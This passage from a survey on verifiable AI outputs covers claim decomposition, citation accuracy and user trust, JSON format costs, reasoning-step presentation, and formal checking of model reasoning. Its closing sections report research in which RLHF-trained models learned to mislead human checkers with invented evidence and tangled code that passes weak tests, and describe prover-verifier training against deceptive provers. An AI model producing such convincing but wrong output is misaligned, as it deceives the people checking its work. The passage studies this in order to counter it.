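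### When smaller claims help

Pointers work only with structured data. For other texts, a model has to find the claims and somebody has to find the evidence. Much of the current work builds on FActScore, a measure that Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It divides a long answer into short factual claims and reports the share that a reference source supports.

A sentence that joins two unrelated facts is easier to check when it is divided into separate claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that a prime minister announced a $50 billion stimulus "and the unemployment rate fell to 3.8%". An article about the stimulus would not show whether the unemployment figure is correct, and a search for the whole sentence may find sources for neither fact. The paper cites Min and colleagues, among others, as finding that systems check such claims much more accurately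 after splitting them.

Later work found that the benefit of splitting claims depends on the evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) used real-world claims divided into parts, each with a verdict and evidence that people had matched to it by hand. Splitting improved accuracy when each part had its own evidence and the verdicts on the parts were reliable. When the verdicts were noisy or the evidence was collected only for the whole claim, splitting made no difference or made the results worse. This makes sense because giving every part the same documents adds chances to make a mistake without adding information. Splitting is still attractive because a false claim often contains a good deal that is true, and a reader benefits from knowing which part to distrust. In this dataset, about 20% of the whole claims were false, but only about 8% of the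 parts were.

Dividing text into claims can itself introduce errors. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking long answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of the 120 divided passages it inspected. In five, the rewritten claim had shifted slightly in meaning. Others were only partly divided or contained a pronoun with nothing to refer to, like "there" in the clinic summary. Correcting these by hand barely changed the scores, so division was probably not the weakest step in that system. According to *CREDENCE*, a model asked to repair its own division can create new compound claims while splitting the old ones.

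Dividing a text into twice as many claims also roughly doubles the work of checking it if every claim needs its own search and verdict. False alarms become more likely too. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, independently of one another. A completely correct text has a 19% chance of getting at least one flag if it is divided into 4 claims, and a 64% chance if it is divided into 20. A team that rejects every flagged text would therefore reject most correct texts divided into 20 claims. False alarms do much less damage if a person reviews only the flagged claims, because 20 correct claims produce one false flag on average, which might take a minute to deal with. Small claims are therefore more useful when the checker's verdict applies to each claim rather than to the whole text.

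In *PaperTrail*, the model extracts the papers' claims once, before anyone asks a question, and the system reuses them for every later question. Each answer is new, so the system has to divide it into claims and match them to the papers' claims while the user waits. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this took about 90 seconds per question on average.

### How often citations support their sentences

Chatbots that search the web usually attach a citation to a sentence, which is less precise than a pointer to a field. The cited page may not exist, may be about something else, or may support only part of the sentence.

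The most thorough measurements cover "deep research" systems, which search repeatedly and then write reports of several pages. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two of them. On a set of 100 research tasks published in 2025, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. At those rates, a report with 50 citations would have 11 unsupported citations from Deep Research and 3 from Claude. On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark built from tasks that people had given to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% on citation quality and 68% on factual accuracy. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so their results can't be compared directly. The same paper notes that such benchmarks judge whether a source supports a claim but don't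 check whether every cited address exists.

The scores depend heavily on what counts as support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a way to train research agents, uses a model to judge citations. Under the model's instructions, a cited passage counts as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the statement. The clinic's records would therefore count as relevant to the whole second sentence, including the doubtful conclusion. A separate instruction has the model find factual sentences with no citation and give them a score of zero. Without that second test, a system could raise its score by citing only its safest sentences.

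When a citation is wrong, it also helps to know where the mistake arose. A research system may contain several agents, and a claim can stop matching its source at any stage. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) samples up to ten sentences from each agent on each of 20 tasks, discards those that need no citation, and checks the rest to get a mistake rate for every agent. These rates help developers find and repair the faulty agent, but they don't help a reader who already has the report.

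### Links that few people open

A citation makes checking easier only for readers who use it. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that people very rarely clicked on the sources in Google's AI summaries. The Decoder reported this under the headline *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. People looking up something minor may have had no reason to check, but studies of chatbots also found low rates. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) includes a user study in which ChatGPT's users checked the most, hovering over about 22% of references and clicking on about 12%. Users were highly satisfied with most platforms, including some with less accurate references.

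Experiments show that unopened citations raise people's trust, so they can do harm. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI summaries for nine questions on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. Some people saw no references, while others saw references, some valid and some invented or broken. References raised trust and willingness to share the answer, and invalid references raised both as much as valid ones did. People who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the answers, so the links prompted some checking.

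In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. The answers came with no citations, one or five. Some people got relevant links, found by a web search on the answer, while others got random links, taken from a different participant's question. Citations raised trust, and one raised it as much as five. Random citations raised it less than relevant ones. The difference from Li and Aral's result may be due to the study's design, since hovering over a citation showed its web address, and an address about a different subject is easy to notice.

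People in that experiment checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, even though hovering over a citation number counted as checking. When they checked an answer with random citations, they gave it an average trust score of 7.55 out of 10, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could be due to chance. So the extra trust seems to disappear once people check. But sceptical people may also be more likely to check, and we can't separate these effects using this study.

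Websites where people vote for the better of two answers give mixed evidence on whether readers notice if citations support their claims. On *Search Arena* (2025), voters preferred answers with more citations. Citations that didn't support their claims helped an answer almost as much as ones that did (0.27 against 0.29 in the statistical model), and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. *SciArena* (2025), a similar comparison for questions about scientific literature, found that users clearly preferred correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging answers to research questions preferred fewer but more varied citations, and penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. The results may differ because readers who know a subject, or care about its literature, check citations more carefully.

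There is also evidence that sources help people avoid errors. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of people using AI to complete a task. Sources were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations without sources could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They attribute this to the effort of checking, since a source makes an answer easier to test, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. Few of the studies measured whether people checked anything, so this is still partly a guess.

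These findings are compatible if citations help the readers who open them but make the others less careful. Suppose, as an invented example, that readers catch 30% of errors in answers without citations. With citations, readers who open them catch 90%, and those who don't catch 20%. If 10% of readers open the citations, the overall detection rate is 27%, slightly worse than without them. Detection improves only if more than one reader in seven opens them. As with the structured format in the cost account, measuring how long readers take wouldn't reveal this drop in detection.

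A more detailed display doesn't necessarily change what people do. *PaperTrail* compared its claim-and-evidence view with a simpler display that highlighted source text. With the claim-and-evidence view, people trusted the model less but didn't rely on it significantly less, perhaps because checking still took effort.

### Valid JSON with wrong values

When another program will read the output, teams often ask for a fixed format such as JSON. The clinic summary could become:

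`{"clinic": "Northgate", "missed_before": 400, "missed_after": 300, "prevented": 100}`

A schema lists the fields an output must contain and the type of value each one takes. Software can instantly check an output against the schema and confirm that `prevented` is there and contains a number, but this check can't establish whether the reminders prevented anything. Requiring a `source` field doesn't solve this. If the schema forbids empty values, a model with no source must still enter something in the field to pass.

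Nearly all current models can produce valid JSON, but getting the values right is much harder. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), the highest share of correct values was 83.0% for text sources, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio. Ray, cited in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026), recommends separately reporting the rate of answers that are validly formatted but wrong, because a single "pass rate" would hide them.

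The format can also make the answer worse. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML, and that stricter requirements lowered accuracy more. Researchers have since disagreed about how general this is. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) cites a reply by Yuan and colleagues, who found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios. It also cites Ray's finding that strict enforcement made every output valid but lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 percentage points.

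In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) examined two possible causes of the loss. One was the formatting instruction, which gives the model a second task while it is solving the problem. The other was constrained decoding, in which software blocks any next piece of text that would break the format. They tested ten models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, with and without the blocking. Among six models with publicly available weights, the instruction alone lowered average accuracy by between 0.9 and 6.6 points. Blocking added a smaller loss. Three of the four commercial models, all fairly recent, lost no accuracy on average from the instruction. One of them, GPT-5.4 nano, still lost 59 points on mathematics when software enforced XML, so a team should test its own combination of model and format.

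The remedy that worked was to let the model answer freely and then convert the answer in a second step. Fan tested the same idea on 100 hard competition problems, with these percentages of right answers:

| Model | Free reasoning | JSON from the start | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0 | 54.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 42.0 | 58.3 |
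| GPT-4o mini | 59.6 | 37.4 | 56.7 |

The Haiku result appears to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found no loss for the same model. The results probably differ because of how much the JSON had to contain. Fan's template ran to 1,774 characters and required separate fields for the known values, the approach and every verified step. Haiku often reached its length limit before finishing. GPT-4o mini's results in another test also fit this explanation. It solved 60% of the problems when it could reason freely, 51% when it only had to return valid JSON, and 34% with the long template. It solved 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call, which in practice left no room for reasoning.

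Fan argues that a format reduces accuracy when the problem is already hard for the model, and that stronger models would show losses on harder problems. His evidence for the strongest model he tested, Opus 4.7, is thin. With JSON, it solved seven fewer of 133 competition mathematics problems. His paper is also a single-author preprint. But both papers support the same precaution, which takes only a second model call, though that call adds to s.

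### Choosing the size of a claim and the precision of a link

It makes sense to split a text into claims according to the sources needed to check them. "Missed appointments fell from 400 to 300" can stay whole because both numbers can be checked against one table. The stimulus and the unemployment rate need separate claims because they have to be checked against different sources. Splitting further adds searches and false alarms, and there is no reason to expect it to catch more errors.

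Every claim should keep the relevant name, date and place, and every percentage should appear with what it is a percentage of. The shopping-site figure was misleading because it omitted these details.

A conclusion should be a separate claim, even if it takes up only half a sentence. It should point to the facts it rests on and to any evidence that those facts are enough to support it. If there is no such evidence, the text should present the conclusion as the model's inference, so that the reader knows to check it closely. Similarly, when a problem is divided into subproblems, each may be solved correctly and the final answer may still not follow from the solutions.

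The best link is the narrowest one that contains everything the reader needs to check the claim. A copied number needs a link to a field, and a calculated number needs a link to the steps of the calculation. A statement in prose usually needs a passage with about a sentence on either side, which is how *PaperTrail* displays evidence. A link to a 40-page report is easy for the model to produce, but every reader then has to search the report. A link to half a sentence may leave out an exception in the next sentence.

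It also helps to show the source passage beside the claim. People hover over citations more often than they click them, and they might read a visible passage more often still, although the studies above didn't test that. Where few readers will check anything, someone should be assigned to open a random sample of links. If 5 of 50 don't support their claims, the team can estimate that roughly 10% of its citations fail. It couldn't learn this by counting citations or asking readers whether they were satisfied.

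## Showing reasoning steps so that errors can be found

A model can also show the steps that lead to its answer, so that a reader can look for the step that went wrong. Models often write such steps anyway, so this is one of the easiest forms of structure to ask for. But like citations, steps only help readers who check them.

### When people check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments, with 731 participants in total, on what makes people check an AI's suggestions. In the main task, participants worked out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through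 a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, which is 1 − d when a person is the checker.

Drawing the path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by comparing the effort of solving the maze, checking the path and simply accepting the suggestion. Checking the path through a small maze takes about as much effort as solving the maze, so drawing the path doesn't help. In a large maze, checking takes much less effort than solving, so more people check the path.

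Other experiments varied the effort of checking and the reward for correct answers. Some participants got the path as written directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. Although the directions contained the same information as the drawing, people accepted more wrong suggestions with them than with the drawing, and no fewer than with no explanation. When the path turned blue after passing through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version. A real model couldn't mark its errors like this, because that would require knowing where they are. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

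*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations improve people's decisions only when they let the reader verify the answer. It lists 29 comparisons from earlier studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 24 of them, the explanation did not allow verification. Typically, it highlighted the words or factors that had influenced the model most. In 21 of these 24, the person and the AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone. In the other three they did, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five comparisons, the explanation allowed verification, and the pair outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone every time. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results had been published, so they may have slightly exaggerated the pattern.

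A drawn path is a witness, like the factors 83 and 97, and has the same kind of limit. A valid path proves that an exit can be reached, but a path through a wall doesn't prove that the exit is unreachable. To check which of three exits is nearest, a reader would need the shortest path to each. A reader who finds a flaw in an explanation still has to find the right answer.

How much written reasoning helps with verification depends on how easily a reader can check the steps. A reader can confirm each calculation in a chain of arithmetic and look for anything missing. But to check a step such as "the tone of this review is mostly positive", the reader has to read the review and judge its tone, which was the original task.

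### The same arithmetic as text, code or a graph

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen et al., 2025) tested whether the way steps are presented affects how well people find errors. In the study, 125 undergraduates judged four- to seven-step solutions to school arithmetic problems. Each faulty solution contained one of nine kinds of error, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a wrong unit conversion. Students who rejected a solution also had to name the faulty step.

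One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet, and the length is 120 inches, or 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. The plain format presents these steps to the student as ordinary text. The interactive text format shows them one at a time, the pseudo-code format turns each into a line of code, and the graph format draws each quantity as a box with lines from the quantities used to calculate it. All three interactive formats also keep the problem in view, summarise its numbers and give each quantity its own colour.

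Each student used one format and judged ten solutions.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

People were significantly better at judging solutions and identifying the faulty step with each interactive format than with plain text. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three interactive formats, and time did not differ significantly between any two formats. The paper reports the same test statistic for the overall comparisons of accuracy, localisation and time, which is almost certainly a copying error, so the pairwise comparisons are more reliable.

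The first column is hard to interpret because nine of each student's ten solutions were wrong. Someone who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%, better than the average student in any format. A balanced score, which gives right and wrong solutions equal weight however many there are of each, would be 50% for that strategy. Zhou and colleagues chose this mix to cover all nine kinds of error without tiring people, and they acknowledge the imbalance.

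The published averages still put bounds on the detection rate. Plain-text readers caught between 71% of the errors, if they all accepted the one correct solution, and 82%, if they all rejected it. The same calculation gives 84% to 95% for readers of the graph, so they caught more errors on average, however either group judged the correct solution.

The false-alarm rate, f, is much less certain, because the study had only about 30 judgements of correct solutions per format. This rate matters more in ordinary use, where most solutions are right. Suppose that 10% of solutions are wrong and that the graph raises the detection rate, d, from 76% to 90%, the midpoints of the two ranges. Readers would then catch about 1.4 more errors per 100 solutions. If the graph also raised f by two percentage points, they would reject 1.8 more correct solutions per 100.

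### Plain steps against plans and subproblems

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, got what looks like the opposite result. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic problems, factual questions and logic puzzles in six formats, and 50 students evaluated the solutions. The formats were a direct answer, plain reasoning steps, a plan followed by its execution, answers to a series of smaller questions, a filled-in general template for the type of problem, and a set of sampled solutions with a majority vote.

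About half of the solutions in each of the four formats below contained a planted error. The right-step column covers only the people who named a particular step.

| Format | Noticed an error | Named the right step | False alarms | Chosen as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 of 50 |
| Plan, then execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 of 50 |
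| Series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 of 50 |
| Template, then its use | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 of 50 |

With plain steps, people located the error 95.5% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 7.7%. With the plan format, which was the most popular, they located it 57.1% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 19.2%. Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people prefer are not the ones that help them most.

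The counts support only part of this. The plan format was more popular by two votes, and the difference in false alarms comes from three answers, so chance could easily explain either. The detection rates are nearly equal. The localisation gap is much less likely to be chance, but the plan format's score comes from only six problems with planted errors, each judged by about four people, so one or two badly placed errors could have lowered it a lot. Of the 12 people who found the faulty step in a plan, none chose the type of error the researchers had intended, compared with 10 of 21 for plain steps. This suggests that some of the errors planted in plans were ambiguous. For example, if a plan contains a mistake and the execution repeats it, a reader could reasonably name either step.

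The study's design probably also made errors easier to notice, because each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some with errors and some without. Someone who has read three solutions that give 50 square feet will distrust a fourth that gives 60. That may be why more than 90% of readers noticed the error in every format.

Participants also rated whether they would verify the reasoning before making a real decision, from 1 ("I would definitely verify it") to 5 ("I would not verify it"). The average was 1.84 for the direct answer and between 2.30 and 2.64 for the other five formats. These are only stated intentions, but if showing steps makes people feel that the checking has been done, fewer of them will look for errors the steps could reveal.

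### Why the two studies may disagree

Zhou and colleagues added structure by making the same reasoning easier to navigate, while Lim and colleagues added it by changing what the model wrote. Lim and colleagues' changes often meant more reading, since a plan is extra text to check, and they acknowledge that differences in length and wording may account for some of their results.

The structures also helped readers check different things. If a solution wrongly converts 120 inches to 12 feet, the graph puts the two quantities in neighbouring boxes, so the reader has one conversion to check. A plan that reads "convert both lengths to feet, then multiply" is correct even if the conversion is wrong. The plan helps readers judge the method, but they rarely need help with that in school arithmetic.

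However, the graph may account for little of the improvement. Interactive text, which had no graph, raised error localisation from 66.1% to 79.3%. Keeping the problem visible, colouring the quantities or showing one step at a time might be enough to produce that gain, but the study can't separate their effects because all the interactive formats shared most of these features.

The share of wrong solutions also affects how well readers score. A suspicious reader scored well in Zhou and colleagues' study, where 90% of solutions were wrong, but would have raised many false alarms in the other study. The larger study also collected roughly 280 judgements of faulty solutions per format, compared with 24 for plain steps in the smaller one.

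I would therefore give more weight to the finding that linked, navigable steps help people locate errors in arithmetic than to the finding that plans hinder them. Neither study gives a reliable false-alarm rate. Lim and colleagues recorded how long people took but did not publish the times, so there is no evidence on whether plans slow readers down. A team that wants only short, checkable reasoning can start with plain steps and put the original problem beside them. A plan is worth adding when the choice of method is in doubt.

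To build interactive pages, Zhou and colleagues had a model label every quantity and step, then had a model combine the labels with a template. The template only has to be made once, but every new solution needs the model calls, and a labelling error could send a reader to the wrong number.

### Checking the shape of the reasoning

Software can check some properties of reasoning steps before anyone reads them. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write its reasoning in a fixed notation that states each step's name, inputs and outputs. The notation looks like Python, but no interpreter runs it, so a step can involve judgement, such as finding a blood pressure reading in a doctor's notes.

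One task was to calculate medical scores from a patient's notes. The model lists the rules for the score, finds the patient's value for each, decides whether the rule applies and adds up the points. The researchers wrote short tests, which they call audits, to check these steps. One audit checks whether the model skipped any rules by comparing the number it listed with the number it evaluated.

About 14% of the solutions failed that audit. The final answer was right in 21% of the failures and 47% of the passes, so a failure is a useful warning. But these figures imply that the audit caught only about 20% of the wrong answers and flagged about 7% of the right ones. Because the audit counts steps without checking their content, a model that evaluates every rule with the wrong patient measurement will pass.

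An audit can also be too strict. On a second task, which used formulas instead of rules, one audit recalculated the model's arithmetic and failed 49% of solutions. The failed solutions had the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 83% for the rest. The benchmark accepts answers within a small tolerance, but the audit required exact equality, so it probably flagged a lot of harmless rounding. A team that used this audit to decide which answers to review would send about half of them to a person and find errors no more often than if it had picked answers at random.

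Audits are more valuable where following the procedure matters in itself. In one of Leng and colleagues' examples, the model uses the wrong measurement for one rule, skips another and doesn't check the units for a third, yet still reaches the right score. This solution would pass a test of the final answer, but a hospital that requires staff to apply every rule would want to know about the errors, because they could give another patient the wrong score. The count of rules would reveal the skipped rule but not the wrong measurement.

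People have to write these audits for each task. To avoid that work, Leng and colleagues also tried a statistical audit, which learns which sequences of steps are common and flags unusual ones. In one version, answers on the formula task were right 97% of the time in the most typical third of solutions and 72% in the least typical third. The gap was about as wide on the rules task. But when they tested a prompted model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, on the rules task, the most typical solutions were right slightly less often, although that difference could be due to chance. The method can miss a mistake that a model makes often, because the steps containing it look typical.

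The fixed notation did not lower the trained model's accuracy overall. The model averaged 59.9% across ten benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for a similar model trained to reason in ordinary prose. The comparison is only approximate because the two models learned from somewhat different examples. Unlike training for legibility, this training taught the model a notation that software can audit.

### Translating each step into logic

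*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to translate each step of ordinary prose reasoning into a logical formula, and a solver to test whether the formula follows from what came before.

In their example, a document states that children qualify for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his father Bob, qualifies in 2023. The model's reasoning includes the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". The solver can't derive this from his birth year alone, because it has no rule relating age to birth year. The system therefore prompts a model for the missing premise, and the model supplies "someone's age is at most the current year minus their birth year". The solver confirms that this premise is consistent with the earlier statements and that the step now follows. The system then adds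 the premise and the step to its list of accepted statements.

A step can fail in three ways:

- It contradicts the accepted statements, as "Charlie is 20 in 2023" would.
- It is ungrounded, meaning that the system cannot find premises from which it follows. "Charlie is at most 15" should fail like this. (The paper describes it as a contradiction, but an upper limit of 18 doesn't rule out being 15.)
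- It is untranslatable, because the system cannot express it in the kind of logic that the solver handles.

If every step passes, the reader gets a list of premises, each marked as coming from the source or from common sense. The solver guarantees that the translated conclusion follows from the translated premises, but not that the premises are true. A model supplies the premises and is tasked with finding support for each step, so it may invent a rule to justify a mistake. In the example, the premise for the opening step was identical to the step itself, so passing the solver's check gave no further reason to believe it.

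To catch bad premises, the system can have another model judge them. On questions about tax law, that model accepted 84% of the common-sense premises and judged 93.5% of the premises taken from documents to be supported. A person who needs more assurance still has to read the list of premises, but this may be quicker than following the reasoning because the solver has already checked the deductions.

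The translation can also go wrong without visibly failing, as it did with the technicians in the repair shop. Even the published example contains a small mistake. A comment beside the formula for Charlie's age reads "charlie age <18", but the formula allows him to be 18. A reader who trusted the comment would misunderstand what the solver had checked.

Feng and colleagues tested the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of questions. The last column, computed from the others, shows how many correct answers did not pass.

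| Test set | Answers right overall | Reasoning that passed | Right answers among passes | Right answers that did not pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, logic | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 44% |
| BioASQ, biomedicine | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 74% |
| SARA, tax law | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 83% |

On logic questions, a pass is good evidence that the answer is right. On biomedical questions it is barely evidence, since 84.3% of the answers that passed were right, compared with 81.4% without any check. The tax-law result is slightly better, but so few solutions passed that a reviewer would still have to examine 85% of all solutions. The logic questions include their rules, but questions in law and medicine leave more unstated, so the model has to supply more premises.

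Some of the right answers in the last column may have failed because the model reached them through a faulty step. Those failures are false alarms for someone who only needs the answer, but not for a lawyer who has to defend the reasoning.

The system can also send the problems it flags back to the model and ask for a revision. These revisions raised the share of solutions that passed by an average of 46% relative to the starting rate, and the share that both passed and had the right answer by 41%. Some of that gain may come from the model writing steps that are easier to translate.

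### Explanations that software can compare with code

Explanations about code suit this method better because software can test their claims against the code. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) describes a system in which a model answers a question about a program and explains its reasoning in prose. The system extracts a formal version of the explanation and uses verification tools to check the steps.

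Suppose a model claims that a variable always has a value before the program uses it, because an earlier loop sets the variable and always runs at least once. A tool can check the code to see whether the loop could run zero times, so a person doesn't have to judge whether the claim is plausible, as they would with a common-sense premise about tax law.

The paper argues that a model is useful even though the verification tools could be given the original question directly, because models are good at ignoring irrelevant code and can work without an elaborate setup, while the tools tend to be overly cautious. The model therefore finds an argument and the tools only check it, much as a certifying program finds a witness for a simpler checker to verify.

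The results are promising, but the tests were small. The system validated the model's explanations for 13 of 20 errors involving variables without a value. The other seven explanations are not necessarily wrong, so a developer would still have to read them. In a separate test, the model judged whether two programs behave the same way, and the system caught 6 of its 8 wrong judgements. With only eight cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about a third to nearly 100%.

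The extraction is the weak point here too. If the model's explanation depends on the loop running at least once and the formal version omits that condition, a faulty argument may pass every check. The extracted version might also describe a different loop, in which case every check would be correct but irrelevant to the answer. A developer who relies on the result should be able to see each formal claim beside the sentence it came from and the lines of code it describes.

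### A readable trace may not be how the model got its answer

Even if every step is right, the steps may not describe the process that produced the answer. A model might have recalled that the bathroom measures 50 square feet and then written out a calculation to match. Lim and colleagues cite experiments in which Turpin and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning can leave out factors that determined its answer.

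Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, it matters little whether the steps shown are the ones the model used, if the reader can verify the answer. People also solve problems by intuition and work out a justification afterwards, and that justification can still be sound. A correct calculation of a bathroom's area proves the answer however the model arrived at it. A complete and accurate list of the numbers inside a model would describe how it reached its answer, but no reader could use it to check whether the answer was right.

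Checking the reasoning steps can miss errors when the steps don't settle the decision. A model might recommend rejecting a loan application because of the applicant's short employment history and high debts. Software can confirm both facts, but the model might have recommended approving someone with the same history and debts from another neighbourhood. The written reasons wouldn't reveal this, so somebody would have to change only the address and see whether the recommendation changed.

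## Training models to produce outputs that are easier to check

Training has a large effect on the steps a model writes, even when a prompt asks for clear ones. Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model writes many solutions, each solution gets a score called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model isn't rewarded for writing steps that a reader can follow. If it depends on people's approval, a wrong solution that people accept gets the same reward as a right one.

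### Rewarding only the final answer

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems, rewarding every solution whose final answer was correct. Accuracy rose a lot, but the solutions grew longer because the model began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

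Hired checkers then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They could reliably tell right from wrong solutions written before this training, but they were slower and less accurate with the later ones. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Accuracy fell most on problems the model could not solve reliably, where checking is most useful.

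### Rewarding approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements as the reward. Asking people about every solution would cost too much, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which solutions people would approve of.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes errors harder to catch. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters, small even for 2024, on two tasks. In one, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program for a competition-style problem. People then judged outputs from before and after the training. For the reading task, 35 people recruited online had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes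 per program.

The reading task had two versions. One used a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments, and the other used a reward model trained on votes from a website where people pick the better of two chatbot answers.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Checkers' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
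| Reading, votes on chatbot answers | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy hardly changed. The last column is 1 − d, measured on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, people ended up with a higher error rate than they would have had tossing a coin.

On the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. On the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people typically write two or three simple tests. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so checkers relied on tests instead of reading the code, and some wrong programs passed every test the checkers wrote. When the researchers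 rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the weak reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) tried to reproduce the work in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems with the reading task. The training code cut passages of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left, so the model being trained usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could reward only how good an argument sounded.

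They repeated the version based on chatbot votes, this time with full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The cut passages therefore explain the lack of improvement, but perhaps not all of the original result. Wen told them that the reward model lacked the full passage because human judges in earlier research had not seen the full text either.

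Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from those models still stands. But the reading results are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give both models the text they need. They are better evidence of what happens when the judge can't see the source. The programming results may hold up better, although the experiment's code also cut off about a third of those problems and limited the length of programs, which could have encouraged dense programs. The critics accept the general risk and say it has already appeared in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

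### A game between a prover and a verifier

In a prover-verifier game, the reward depends on both correctness and the reader's approval, whereas rewarding either alone leaves out the other. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, adapting it from the theory of interactive proofs. The verifier, a trusted model with limited abilities, has to answer a yes-or-no question using a message from the prover, a more capable but untrusted model. Training rewards the verifier for the right answer and the prover for getting a "yes", whatever the truth. These rewards conflict only when the right answer is no, so the verifier has to learn which messages it can rely on.

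In one test, Anil and colleagues trained a verifier to decide whether a grid of red and blue squares contained a plus sign of a particular colour. The verifier could look at only part of the grid, and the prover could send it a location. After training, the prover sent the location of the plus if there was one, and otherwise the location of the patch that looked most like it. The verifier accepted the real pluses and rejected the lookalikes. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it, but the verifier still accepted no false claims. A verifier that had trained with an always-honest prover accepted every false claim.

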